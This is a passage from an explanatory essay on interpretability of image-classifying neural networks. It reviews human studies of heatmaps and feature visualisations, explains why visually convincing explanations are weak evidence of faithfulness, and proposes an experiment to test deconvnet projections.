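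With BagNet, people identified the network's choice for 50.4% of the birds it got right and 30.0% of those it got wrong. BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by design because their sums determine its answer, so people only had to find the heatmap with the most evidence. Faithful heatmaps can therefore fail to show people what the network chose, in this case probably because the top few looked too similar.

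*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE mainly for how it evaluated the other two networks, which compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. HIVE hid the activation values that these networks use and asked for fine-grained ratings, on which people often disagree. These objections matter less for Grad-CAM and BagNet.

Two other studies asked people to judge predictions. Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) had people use explanations to decide whether a network was right. According to Kim and colleagues, they found, as HIVE did, that automatic scores for heatmaps are poor guides to how well people do. Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang (2020) had people look for wrongly predicted labels with and without explanations, a comparison missing from HIVE. Borowski and colleagues list it among the studies in which explanations did harm.

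### Why an attractive picture is weak evidence

A sharp, recognisable picture is weak evidence of faithfulness if unfaithful methods often produce equally good ones. Suppose that 95% of faithful pictures and 90% of unfaithful ones look convincing, and that a viewer initially thinks a picture is equally likely to be either. After seeing a convincing picture, the viewer should put the chance that it is faithful at $0.95/(0.95+0.90)$, or about 51%. These figures are invented, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation have a similar problem, because the backward ReLU can recover much of the photograph even in a network with random weights.

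Zeiler and Fergus, and later Springenberg and colleagues, chose methods partly by how good the pictures looked, which makes this worse. If researchers keep whichever variant looks best, nearly every published picture will look good, so looking good will be weak evidence that a picture is faithful. A method's pictures can become sharper because they show more of what the network computes or because they copy more of the photograph.

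Making a feature visualisation look natural can also conflict with its purpose. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's mask, random crops and noise, the images looked less like photographs by the researchers' measures but activated the unit more than twice as strongly, with the class score rising from 5.12 to 11.7. They acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that showing a false cue might require an unnatural image.

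People's impressions of the pictures can also be too harsh, so asking whether a picture makes sense is a poor substitute for testing what people can do with it. In Borowski and colleagues' study, participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesised images were and rated them neutral on average, but they answered correctly 82% of the time.

### A test for projections

These experiments, from 2020 to 2023, tested feature visualisations, photographs, occlusion maps and several other heatmaps, but none showed people a deconvnet projection. The results for photographs apply in part, because Zeiler and Fergus printed each projection beside the image patch it came from. It is still unknown whether the projection adds anything to the patch.

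A fairly small extension of the 2021 experiment could test whether projections help people by showing what a particular unit responds to or only by pointing to a region of the photograph. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image, so a researcher could add two groups without repeating the old ones. One would see nine top-activating photographs with their projections. The other would see the same photographs with projections that start from a different unit at the same positions. If both groups predicted equally well, and better than people who saw only the photographs, the projections would be helping by pointing to a region. If only the first group did better, that would be the first evidence from human predictions that a projection conveys something specific to its unit.
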